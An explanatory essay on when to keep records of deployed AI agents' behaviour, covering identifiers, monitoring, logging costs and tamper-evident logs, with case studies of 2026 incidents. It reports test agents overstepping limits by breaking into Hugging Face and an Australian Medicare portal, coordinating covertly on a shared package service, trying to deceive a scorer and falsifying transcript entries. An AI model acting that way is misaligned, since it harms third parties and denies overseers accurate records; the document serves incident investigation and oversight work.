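# When it is worth recording the behaviour of deployed AI agents

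## What a behavioural history is and what makes it valuable

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to pursue a goal with little human supervision. Its behavioural history is the stored record of what people asked it to do, what it did and what followed. Organisations that run agents often hold some of this material already, because most software writes logs, including the common frameworks for building agents. Whether they should keep more of it, and for how long, depends on how it could be used later. This is harder to judge for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent can disappear within hours of acting and be replaced by a near-identical one at almost no cost.

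Suppose a software company runs a purchasing agent for a school. The company is the agent's *deployer*. The school is its *owner*, because the agent acts on the school's behalf and the school has to answer for its orders. A clerk types a request for forty of the usual printer paper. The supplier's online order form lists quantities in pallets, and the agent buys forty pallets instead of forty boxes. The next morning an administrator deletes the agent and starts another.

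Deleting the agent leaves most of the problem unsolved. The school still has to pay or dispute an invoice. The software company has to work out whether the fault lay in its own instructions, the supplier's form or the clerk's wording, and until it does, the replacement agent will probably make the same mistake. Other schools may be using the same software. A record of the order helps with all of this even after the agent is gone, but it can no longer guide how people deal with that particular agent.

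### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to find out who uses agents, where, why and how. It presents them as options that need more study and does not call for their immediate adoption.

An *agent identifier* is a label that shows others that an agent is acting and, if it is specific enough, which one. On a request to a website, it can be a simple header. On an image, it would be a watermark, which a hostile user may be able to remove. The deployer has to choose which outputs carry the label, who can see it and how specific it is. Identifying a particular agent takes more work, because a supplier who receives an order under that agent's identifier wants some assurance that nobody forged the identifier. Chan and colleagues think this may require cryptographic methods. The label can also carry what they call an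 agent card, which lists test results for the underlying system, the particular agent's tools and permissions, and the people and firms behind it. Even a label without this information would have shown the paper supplier that a machine placed the order, and somebody there might have phoned the school before loading forty pallets.

*Real-time monitoring* means checking an agent's actions as they happen. It can work without storage because the check needs only the current action and a rule to test it against. The deployer's software reads the proposed order, compares the price with a limit, and either lets the order through or holds it for a person to approve. It can then discard the data. Chan and colleagues compare this with a messaging app, which can filter out harmful messages without keeping everyone's chats. This matters to business customers, who may not want another company to store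 their confidential material. By 2024, some cloud providers offered certain customers language models with abuse monitoring and no logging. Some monitoring does require stored data, however. A usage cap needs at least a running count, and a check for unusual behaviour needs some idea of what is usual. The no-logging terms that Google offered at the time also still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours.

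Monitoring also misses any problem that nobody can recognise at the time. A spending limit would have stopped the forty pallets, but it would not stop an agent from placing small orders with the same overpriced supplier every week. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent that screens applications, conducts interviews and picks candidates over a long period. Its decisions could become biased before anyone noticed, and the worst effects might be visible only across many companies at once.

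Finding problems of that kind requires *activity logs*, which are stored records of selected inputs, outputs and actions. A deployer can keep summaries or samples of what the agent did, record only the actions above some threshold of significance, or record everything, as a regulator might demand of an agent in a high-risk setting. For the school, a summary would amount to "ordered printer paper". A log of tool calls would show a quantity of 40 and a unit of one pallet, which is enough to establish what happened. Only the full record of the run, or *transcript*, would include the text of the order form and any reasoning the agent wrote before submitting it, which would help to explain why it happened. More detailed records cost more to keep and analyse, and they expose more about the user.

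The value of extra detail depends on which explanation is in doubt. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of incidents into flaws in the system, features of the context (such as a misleading web page) and errors in how the agent reads, decides or acts, and match them with the records that would reveal them. A user's prompt or a page the agent opened helps identify only contextual causes, while the model's reasoning and actions help identify all three kinds. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a malicious email to extract confidential data. The public advisories describe the leak but not whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway. Those two faults seem to need different fixes. Even written reasoning is not conclusive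 because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, it does not always match the process that produced the action.

A deployer has to decide whether to record before anything goes wrong. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, points out that the manipulated text behind an incident may exist only briefly, before or during the run, so the deployer has to capture it at the time. The agent's own memory is not a safe substitute because, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), existing memory systems may not support an investigation well enough. Ezell and colleagues propose that deployers store complete logs for a default period and extend that period if an investigation requires it. They suggest longer storage for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can make purchases through a user's accounts, even before anyone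 reports an incident.

Logs may also have to be kept long after the agent stops running. Chan and colleagues give two reasons. First, an action's effects can arrive after the agent has stopped. Second, the user may start another agent for the same purpose, perhaps with the same inputs and memory. The later agent in effect continues the earlier one, so an investigator may have to join their logs. Joining them requires some idea of what the two logs have in common.

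### What the record is a record of

When the administrator deletes "the agent", this removes one *instance*, a single running copy with its own context and memory. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance so narrowly that each chat session counts as one, and regenerating a reply within a session creates another. The *configuration* is the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that several instances may share. The software company may be running the same purchasing configuration for two hundred schools. The *model* is the underlying trained system, which other companies may use for different work.

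Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make nearly the same distinctions for issuing security credentials. They separate the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated, and they warn that confusing these leads to solutions that do not fit the problem. A model stays stable until its developer retrains it, a running process is short-lived, and delegated authority lasts as long as the grant. Delegated authority is a permission, but it can be traced to whoever granted it, so it serves much the same purpose as the owner does here.

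| Unit | In the example | After the deletion | What a record tied to it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | The copy that ordered forty pallets | Gone | Establish what happened in this order |
| Configuration | The company's purchasing instructions, tools and spending permissions | Survives if the company keeps or reuses it | Warn of the same error in the replacement and at other schools |
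| Model | The language model underneath | Unaffected | Reveal a weakness that appears under many configurations |
| Owner | The school | Unaffected | Help to settle who pays, and inform suppliers who deal with the school |

One log entry can serve all four purposes if it carries the right labels, but often it doesn't. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the codes programs use to access a service. A log of actions taken with a shared key can't show which agent took them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each instance, so that investigators can tell which of several otherwise identical copies acted. *IDs for AI Systems* uses aircraft tail numbers as its model. A tail number identifies one aircraft and leads to its incident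 and maintenance records, but it can also lead to information about every aircraft of that type. An agent's identifier could work the same way, with incidents filed under the instance, the user or the version of the system. It could stay accessible after the instance has stopped, and it could link an instance to any others that it started.

Starting a new instance from the same or nearly the same configuration is called *re-instantiation*. If the administrator changes nothing, the configuration's record applies fully to the replacement. Each change makes the record less applicable. Suppose the company corrects the instruction about units and moves to a newer model a month later. The pallet mistake is then weaker evidence of what the current agent will do, though there is no exact point at which it stops being evidence.

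*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines a persistent agent as identity, memory and executable code held in durable storage, so the agent survives when its model or the software around it is replaced. This definition suits a user who wants an unfinished task to continue, but it is a poor one for predicting errors because, according to the paper, the model and surrounding software still shape current behaviour. Two logs can therefore count as one history when someone is tracing a task, but as separate histories when someone is judging the agent's reliability. A deployer who joins them should record what changed in between.

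### Accountability, monitoring and reputation

To hold someone accountable for an agent's act, an investigator has to find out which system acted and on whose authority, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which describes the technical schemes for doing so as being at an early stage. One of them is identity binding, which Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define as verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to car licence plates. A trusted intermediary could hold the name privately and release it only when someone with a legal claim needs it. The person or company can still be held accountable after the agent instance is deleted, provided that somebody made the link beforehand.

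A behavioural history can fail because a name in a log is worth little if no one verified it at the time. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined case set in 2030. An assistant offers to speed up a household's internet connection, makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in many cheap agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist. The logs contain an agent that gave its own name and build number, but nobody claims it.

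Arbel and colleagues call the tracing of acts to a human principal "thin" identity. They argue that law will also need "thick" identity, a way to distinguish agents by their stable goals, so that penalties can fall on the agent itself. They reason that owners often cannot foresee or supervise what a capable agent decides, just as an employer cannot prevent every crime by an employee, and that a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, hold that the question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. The case for thick identity has some force where an agent runs for years and controls resources, but none in the school's case, where penalising a deleted instance would change nothing and its replacement had no part in the order. Arbel and colleagues propose creating a lasting entity that could be penalised, a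 company run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans, with assets that a court could reach. Until such an entity exists, a record supports accountability by helping to trace an agent's acts to people.

Records can be used for monitoring, which means spotting trouble in time to act. A live check needs no archive, but somebody has to write its rules, and Chan and colleagues note in the visibility paper that old logs can reveal new kinds of behaviour to check for. For example, the software company could read the log of the pallet order and then add a rule that holds any order whose unit differs from that of the school's last one. The rule would be part of the configuration, so it would cover all two hundred schools. Timing matters more for monitoring than for accountability, because a log that someone opens a month later can still settle an invoice but is too late to stop the paper from being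 delivered. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly asks deployers to run alerts on their audit data as well as protect it from tampering.

Reputation is what others expect of an agent or owner based on past behaviour. It helps a supplier decide whose orders to accept without a deposit, and it can also give agents and owners a reason to behave well. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for agents, explains that honest service may take more effort but keeps future revenue coming, while opportunism brings an immediate gain and puts that revenue at risk. This risk deters opportunism only if a bad record stays attached to something with future revenue to lose. Where new names are easy to get, a party can abandon a bad record and return under a new identity, which is known as whitewashing. A rating of the school's deleted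 instance would be useless to the supplier, but a rating of the school, or of the software company's configuration, might well affect the terms the supplier offers.

These uses require different kinds of record. Settling a dispute over an invoice requires exact details about one instance, visible only to a few authorised people. Reputation requires a much shorter record that strangers can read, about a unit that lasts longer than a single instance. Full transcripts with restricted access therefore help accountability a good deal but do almost nothing for reputation.

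### When a record is worth its cost

Whether to keep a record comes down to a comparison of expected benefit with cost. A deployer gains by keeping it when

N × p × L + G > C

Here N is the number of incidents the deployer expects over the period the record covers, p is the chance that the record changes somebody's decision about an incident, and L is the loss that the changed decision avoids. G is the gains that don't depend on an incident, which are improvements to the agent and a better reputation. C is the cost of storing, reading and protecting the record. The record still needs protection after the deployer removes names, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised data.

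As an invented example, suppose the software company expects four wrong orders a year, and that the right decision after each would save it £2,000. A log of tool calls has a one in ten chance of leading to that decision and costs £200 a year. Full transcripts raise the chance to one in four and cost £1,200 a year. Leaving G aside, the tool-call log returns 4 × 0.1 × £2,000 = £800, and the transcripts return 4 × 0.25 × £2,000 = £2,000, so both pass the test. The choice between them depends on whether the extra benefit of the transcripts exceeds their extra cost, which it does only narrowly, by £1,200 to £1,000. With two wrong orders a year, the transcripts return £1,000 and lose money, while the tool-call log still pays for itself. In a real deployment, p would be the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

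If p is zero, the first term is zero however many incidents occur and however bad they are. If the school pays every invoice without argument, the software company never revises its instructions and no outsider may see the logs, then next month's payments and mistakes will be the same whatever the log contains, and the log only adds its own cost. G is also zero, even though it is a separate term, because an agent improves only when a developer changes something after reading the record, and a reputation has value only when a customer or supplier chooses differently because of it.

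The value of a log depends on the chance that it will change a decision, judged before anyone knows what the log contains. A log that confirms a company's plan still had value beforehand if it might have contradicted the plan. The decision can also be someone else's, such as a court's or an insurer's. A log can also affect behaviour without being read. A clerk who knows that the system keeps her exact words may choose them more carefully, but only if she believes that someone would act on the log.

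Much of p therefore depends on factors outside the log. Chan, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post that summarises the paper of the same name, warns that information does not reduce risk unless people have effective processes for using it, and that delay could be harmful. If no employee has the time to read a complete transcript, or the authority to act on it, its p is close to zero. Prior agreements can also lower p. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning accountability to roles or system owners in advance, so that it does not depend on identifying one decisive actor afterwards. If the contract makes the school liable for anything its agent orders, the log is less likely to affect who pays, though it may still show what to repair.

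L counts only the losses that fall on the deployer. If the supplier collects forty pallets at its own expense, the software company saves nothing by preventing the next such order, unless a contract or a court would make it pay or it would lose a customer. L can even be negative, because a record may change a decision to the disadvantage of whoever kept it. Arbel and colleagues expect the makers and users of agents, other things being equal, to prefer that acts be hard to trace back to them. A record can therefore be worth more to everyone combined than it costs, and still fail the test for the only party able to keep it.

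## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI still had transcripts of almost all the agents involved and let outside investigators read them. The case is therefore a fair test of how much investigators can learn from detailed records once the agents are no longer running.

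OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got into its target. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents had no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact one another, but they could all install software packages from a shared service called Artifactory.

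*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the trouble to tasks that had no solution, which ExploitGym's creators put at 30 to 40% of the total. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks began leaving messages for other agents in Artifactory, and dozens joined it within hours. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags directly, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might hold information about how it worked.

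On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day agents used a malicious dataset to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

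### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

OpenAI's connection to the attack came to light through a separate alert on 19 July, when a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around Artifactory. Responders searched files that the agents had stored in an outside account, found Hugging Face credentials among them, and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental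 attack*, says OpenAI realised the connection during this exchange.

The match therefore depended on a few details that happened to appear in both companies' records. An agent identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues describe might not have helped much, because the agents routed much of their traffic through someone else's computer.

OpenAI also missed an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June, during a previous run of the same benchmark, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic brought the service down, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator rights. It then installed a fresh copy of Artifactory and resumed the tests on 7 July.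 According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. In terms of N × p × L, the record existed and the loss it might have prevented was large, but p, the chance that somebody would change a decision because of the record, was low.

### What the transcripts established

Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

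About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The records also show what roles individual agents played. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over its notes and became an organiser. While active, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this organiser. An agent named 38148c found the credentials and the malicious-dataset method. Another, named JAN183411, was the first to run commands on Hugging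 Face's servers and then directed other agents.

The agents had invented these names themselves, and the investigators at first doubted that each belonged to a single agent. They became more confident once they had nearly all the transcripts and could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. The agents also had trouble telling who had written a message. On 13 July one of them admitted that it had posted under another's name by mistake, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever held the key, but nothing linked the key to anything outside the board. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

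The two companies' records supported different accounts of why the agents did it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and inferred from them an attempt to steal the test solutions, according to the technical timeline that Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes. The transcripts point mainly to the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

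| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labelled about 60% as seeking the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or earlier attempts. These categories overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could also reveal how the scorer worked, and the investigators had no time to check the labels closely. Hugging Face's inference is probably incomplete rather than wrong, but the difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were trying to find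 out how OpenAI scored their work.

The agents' reasoning also shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part in the attack. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted anyone.

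Some agents held back. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and from the outside its conduct looked fairly cautious. In one transcript, an agent decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it went on using credentials it had no right to. Hugging Face could see that the machines were still running, but it could not have seen the agent's reason for leaving them alone.

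### How the investigators chose and read the transcripts

The first transcripts that OpenAI supplied, about 285, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way can show a lot about agents already under suspicion but little about how many others took part. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they found the transcripts for only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

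OpenAI then provided all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time they found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the set captured only a little over 90% of the activity because many transcripts had gaps. They could make this estimate only because they had both the messages and the transcripts. A message with no author in the set is good evidence that a transcript is missing, which the investigators could not have learned from the transcripts alone.

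No one could have read all the transcripts in six days, as many ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to deceive people. The model explained what was happening in each passage it picked out and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running on the same model then read the highest-rated passages, along with some random ones, and wrote more than a thousand pages of findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand. They estimate that the work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free.

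The method produced errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The results also depended on the definition used. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches put the figure near 50%. The model's descriptions tended to favour the agent it was reading about. When one agent made a malicious submission to a Hugging Face code repository under a harmless-looking label, the model did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about one in twenty of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

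The message count therefore deserves more trust than the number of attackers or the breakdown of their motives. It comes from the board itself, with some uncertainty about how to count files that agents split into many pieces. The count of 700 attackers depends on the model's judgement of each transcript, and the breakdown of motives on its reading of the attackers' reasoning.

The order of events is partly an estimate. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence about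 accuracy over long stretches without one, and the worst prediction was off by about nine hours. The sequence from credentials to malicious dataset to running commands is reliable because those steps were hours apart. When two agents had the same idea on the same afternoon, it is sometimes impossible to tell which had it first.

### OpenAI's control and the agents' false entries

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the damage they did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents'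 reasoning and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI was forthcoming. It invited them back twice and supplied most of the data they had found missing, which partly supports this. But they admit that while drafting they kept in mind the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. An investigation that depends on the deployer's consent will probably always face some pressure of this kind.

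The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, a recorded action or result did not match what had happened. The agents were experimenting with ways to fool the scorer they imagined, and in the cases the investigators saw, they never mentioned human readers in their reasoning about it. All the false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators knew about from other evidence, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

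OpenAI reports, by contrast, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts that OpenAI handed over. But Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer of the kind the agents feared would have read transcripts like those. Until OpenAI explains which logs it means, its statement is a weak reason to trust the transcripts.

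### Which causes the records could explain

Ezell and colleagues ask developers and deployers to keep three things for investigators: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. By that standard, the evidence from the attack was strong on what the agents read, thought and did, but weak on how the main model came to behave as it did.

| Material | Causal question in this case | What Wijk and colleagues had |
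|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents | Did OpenAI's wording permit the attack? | The instructions, which allowed only one specified flaw |
| Messages the agents read | Did other agents draw them in? | Nearly all of the main board, and little from other channels |
| Reasoning and actions | Did they misunderstand their limits or ignore them? | About 1,300 transcripts, with gaps and some false entries |
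| Documentation of the model and access to it | Did training produce the tendency? | No access to the main model and a redacted account of its training |
| Information about tools | How could isolated agents communicate? | Data from Artifactory and explanations from OpenAI's staff |

The agents' written reasoning shows whether they misread their situation or understood it and went ahead, which the public advisories on EchoLeak did not establish for that system. Many of these agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined it, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have been enough. Written reasoning can mislead, but here it is more believable because it fits what the agents did next.

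The evidence on the question about training comes from OpenAI alone, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI also ran new agents on ExploitGym under different conditions. In preliminary tests, the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products cut the tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. An investigator can rerun agents like this only if the deployer has kept the configuration, but doing so may be a better test of a suspected cause than any number of old transcripts.

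### What tamper-evident logs would have added

A *tamper-evident log* is a log that reveals later changes. The logging software gives each entry a fingerprint, which it calculates from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h<sub>k</sub> = H(h<sub>k−1</sub>, e<sub>k</sub>)

e<sub>k</sub> is entry number k, h<sub>k</sub> is its fingerprint, and H is a hash function, a calculation whose short output changes if any part of the input changes. Suppose someone edits entry 5 in a log of 100. Its fingerprint changes, which changes the fingerprint of entry 6, and so on to the end. Anyone who kept a copy of the original final fingerprint can repeat the calculation and see that the result no longer matches. The copy has to be kept where the editor can't change it, since otherwise the editor can recalculate the chain and replace the copy too.

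Agents may have edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, they had gained enough control over the system that held it to make editing old messages feasible. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed. They think it unlikely that edits changed the board much, but they cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a fingerprint of the board to a separate machine every hour, Wijk and colleagues could have checked for edits.

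The chain would not have exposed the false entries in the transcripts, because they were already false when the logging software wrote them. Likewise, if the school's purchasing agent logged "forty boxes" while the order form received forty pallets, an unbroken chain would prove only that nobody had altered the entry afterwards. The chain also cannot restore what the software never saved. Some of the agents' containers, the closed-off environments in which they worked, reset themselves during the tests and wiped recent activity from the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these resets erased the record of 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

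Investigators can catch an entry that was false from the start only if they have a second record, made by something the agent does not control, such as a network gateway. If the transcript shows an agent listing its files while the gateway recorded a large upload, something is wrong. To hide the upload, the agent would have had to falsify both records consistently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a one in ten chance of falsifying each record without anyone noticing. If the two are independent, its chance of falsifying both is one in a hundred. If one break-in gives it control of both, the chance stays at one in ten. In July the agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory and later full control of the machine it ran on, so a second log on that machine would have added very little.

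The supplier's copy of the order would settle the school's case, because neither the school's agent nor its software company can edit it. Hugging Face's evidence was useful for a similar reason, since the company had no reason to protect OpenAI. It confirmed some of what OpenAI's records showed. For example, Hugging Face says that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing their access that day. But the 17,600 actions came from logs that the attacker had left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs, so they are independent of OpenAI but not necessarily of the agents. The target of an attack is also much less able to tell how many instances were responsible than to record what happened to it. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", while the transcripts show about 700.

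### What the detail about single agents was worth

OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and all use of the research model by 25 July, so no instance was left to correct or penalise when the outside investigators arrived on 29 July. To make those decisions, OpenAI needed an alert, some matching credentials and the knowledge of which evaluation was responsible, but it did not need to know which agent had found the credentials or what JAN183411's reasoning had been. The outside investigation came too late to help in the emergency, and its computing alone cost about $300 per transcript.

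The detail mattered more for deciding what to repair. Separate transcripts show that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack. An investigator with one merged log might have blamed a few ringleaders. The transcripts also show agents arriving at the same ideas independently. PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had started a smaller board five hours before its own, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes separately. Removing any one agent would probably have made little difference. Investigators needed records of many individual instances to establish that the fault lay in the model and the configuration, which OpenAI could use again.

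By linking each agent to its task, OpenAI found that the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of its 898 ExploitGym tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer OpenAI let them reason. Both findings depend on comparing many copies, as Anthropic does with its usage data. OpenAI can act on them by removing the unsolved tasks or watching long runs more closely.

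Wijk and colleagues did not learn until their third visit, when they had nearly all of the transcripts, that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their records. Anyone who had stopped at the first 285 transcripts would have trusted them too much.

Finally, some of what the agents created remained after they stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found signing keys and code that the July attackers had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. To be sure nothing else is left, OpenAI has to know what each agent created and where, even though none of those agents will run again.

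## The Australian Medicare portal: monitoring and delayed discovery

In June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government in September. In July, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shut down a misbehaving agent within an hour of an alert. Both organisations had records of what their agents did, so the two incidents give some idea of how much difference it makes to check those records promptly.

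The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figure in public statistics. It found a way into the non-public part of the service, where it ran commands and read internal files and source code, still looking for the figure. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records. The company apologised for the break-in in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of the company's explanation.

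### From the break-in to the announcement

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
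| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

Most of these dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, and several reports use that date.

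After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching its old training and evaluation runs for other affected organisations. This search, rather than an alarm, led it to the Medicare portal incident. There were billions of runs to cover, going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts the data at about 50 petabytes and the cost of reviewing it at more than US$500,000 a day. Without the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might never have read the record of the Medicare break-in.

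OpenAI then waited at least four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The wait does not seem to have made its account more reliable. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had no evidence of the model accessing credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. OpenAI's public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even when its information is incomplete. That is probably the better policy, because Services Australia needed only a rough location to start looking for the flaw.

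The agency took another five days to act. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before a daily check turned up the email. After the weekend, staff had to confirm that the flaw was real before they agreed to take the portal offline.

### Two sets of records that nobody was reading

OpenAI had the records of the agent's run and Services Australia had its own logs, but neither led anyone to act in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the official investigation to examine why government systems had missed the break-in. At the October hearing, Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

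The agency's logs became useful once it knew what to look for. On 18 September its security staff were still going through them to check that the agent had done no more than the email described. The logs may also show whether somebody else has used the same flaw. Like Hugging Face's evidence, they are outside OpenAI's control, but the agent could run commands on the server and might have reached any logs stored there. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had deleted anything.

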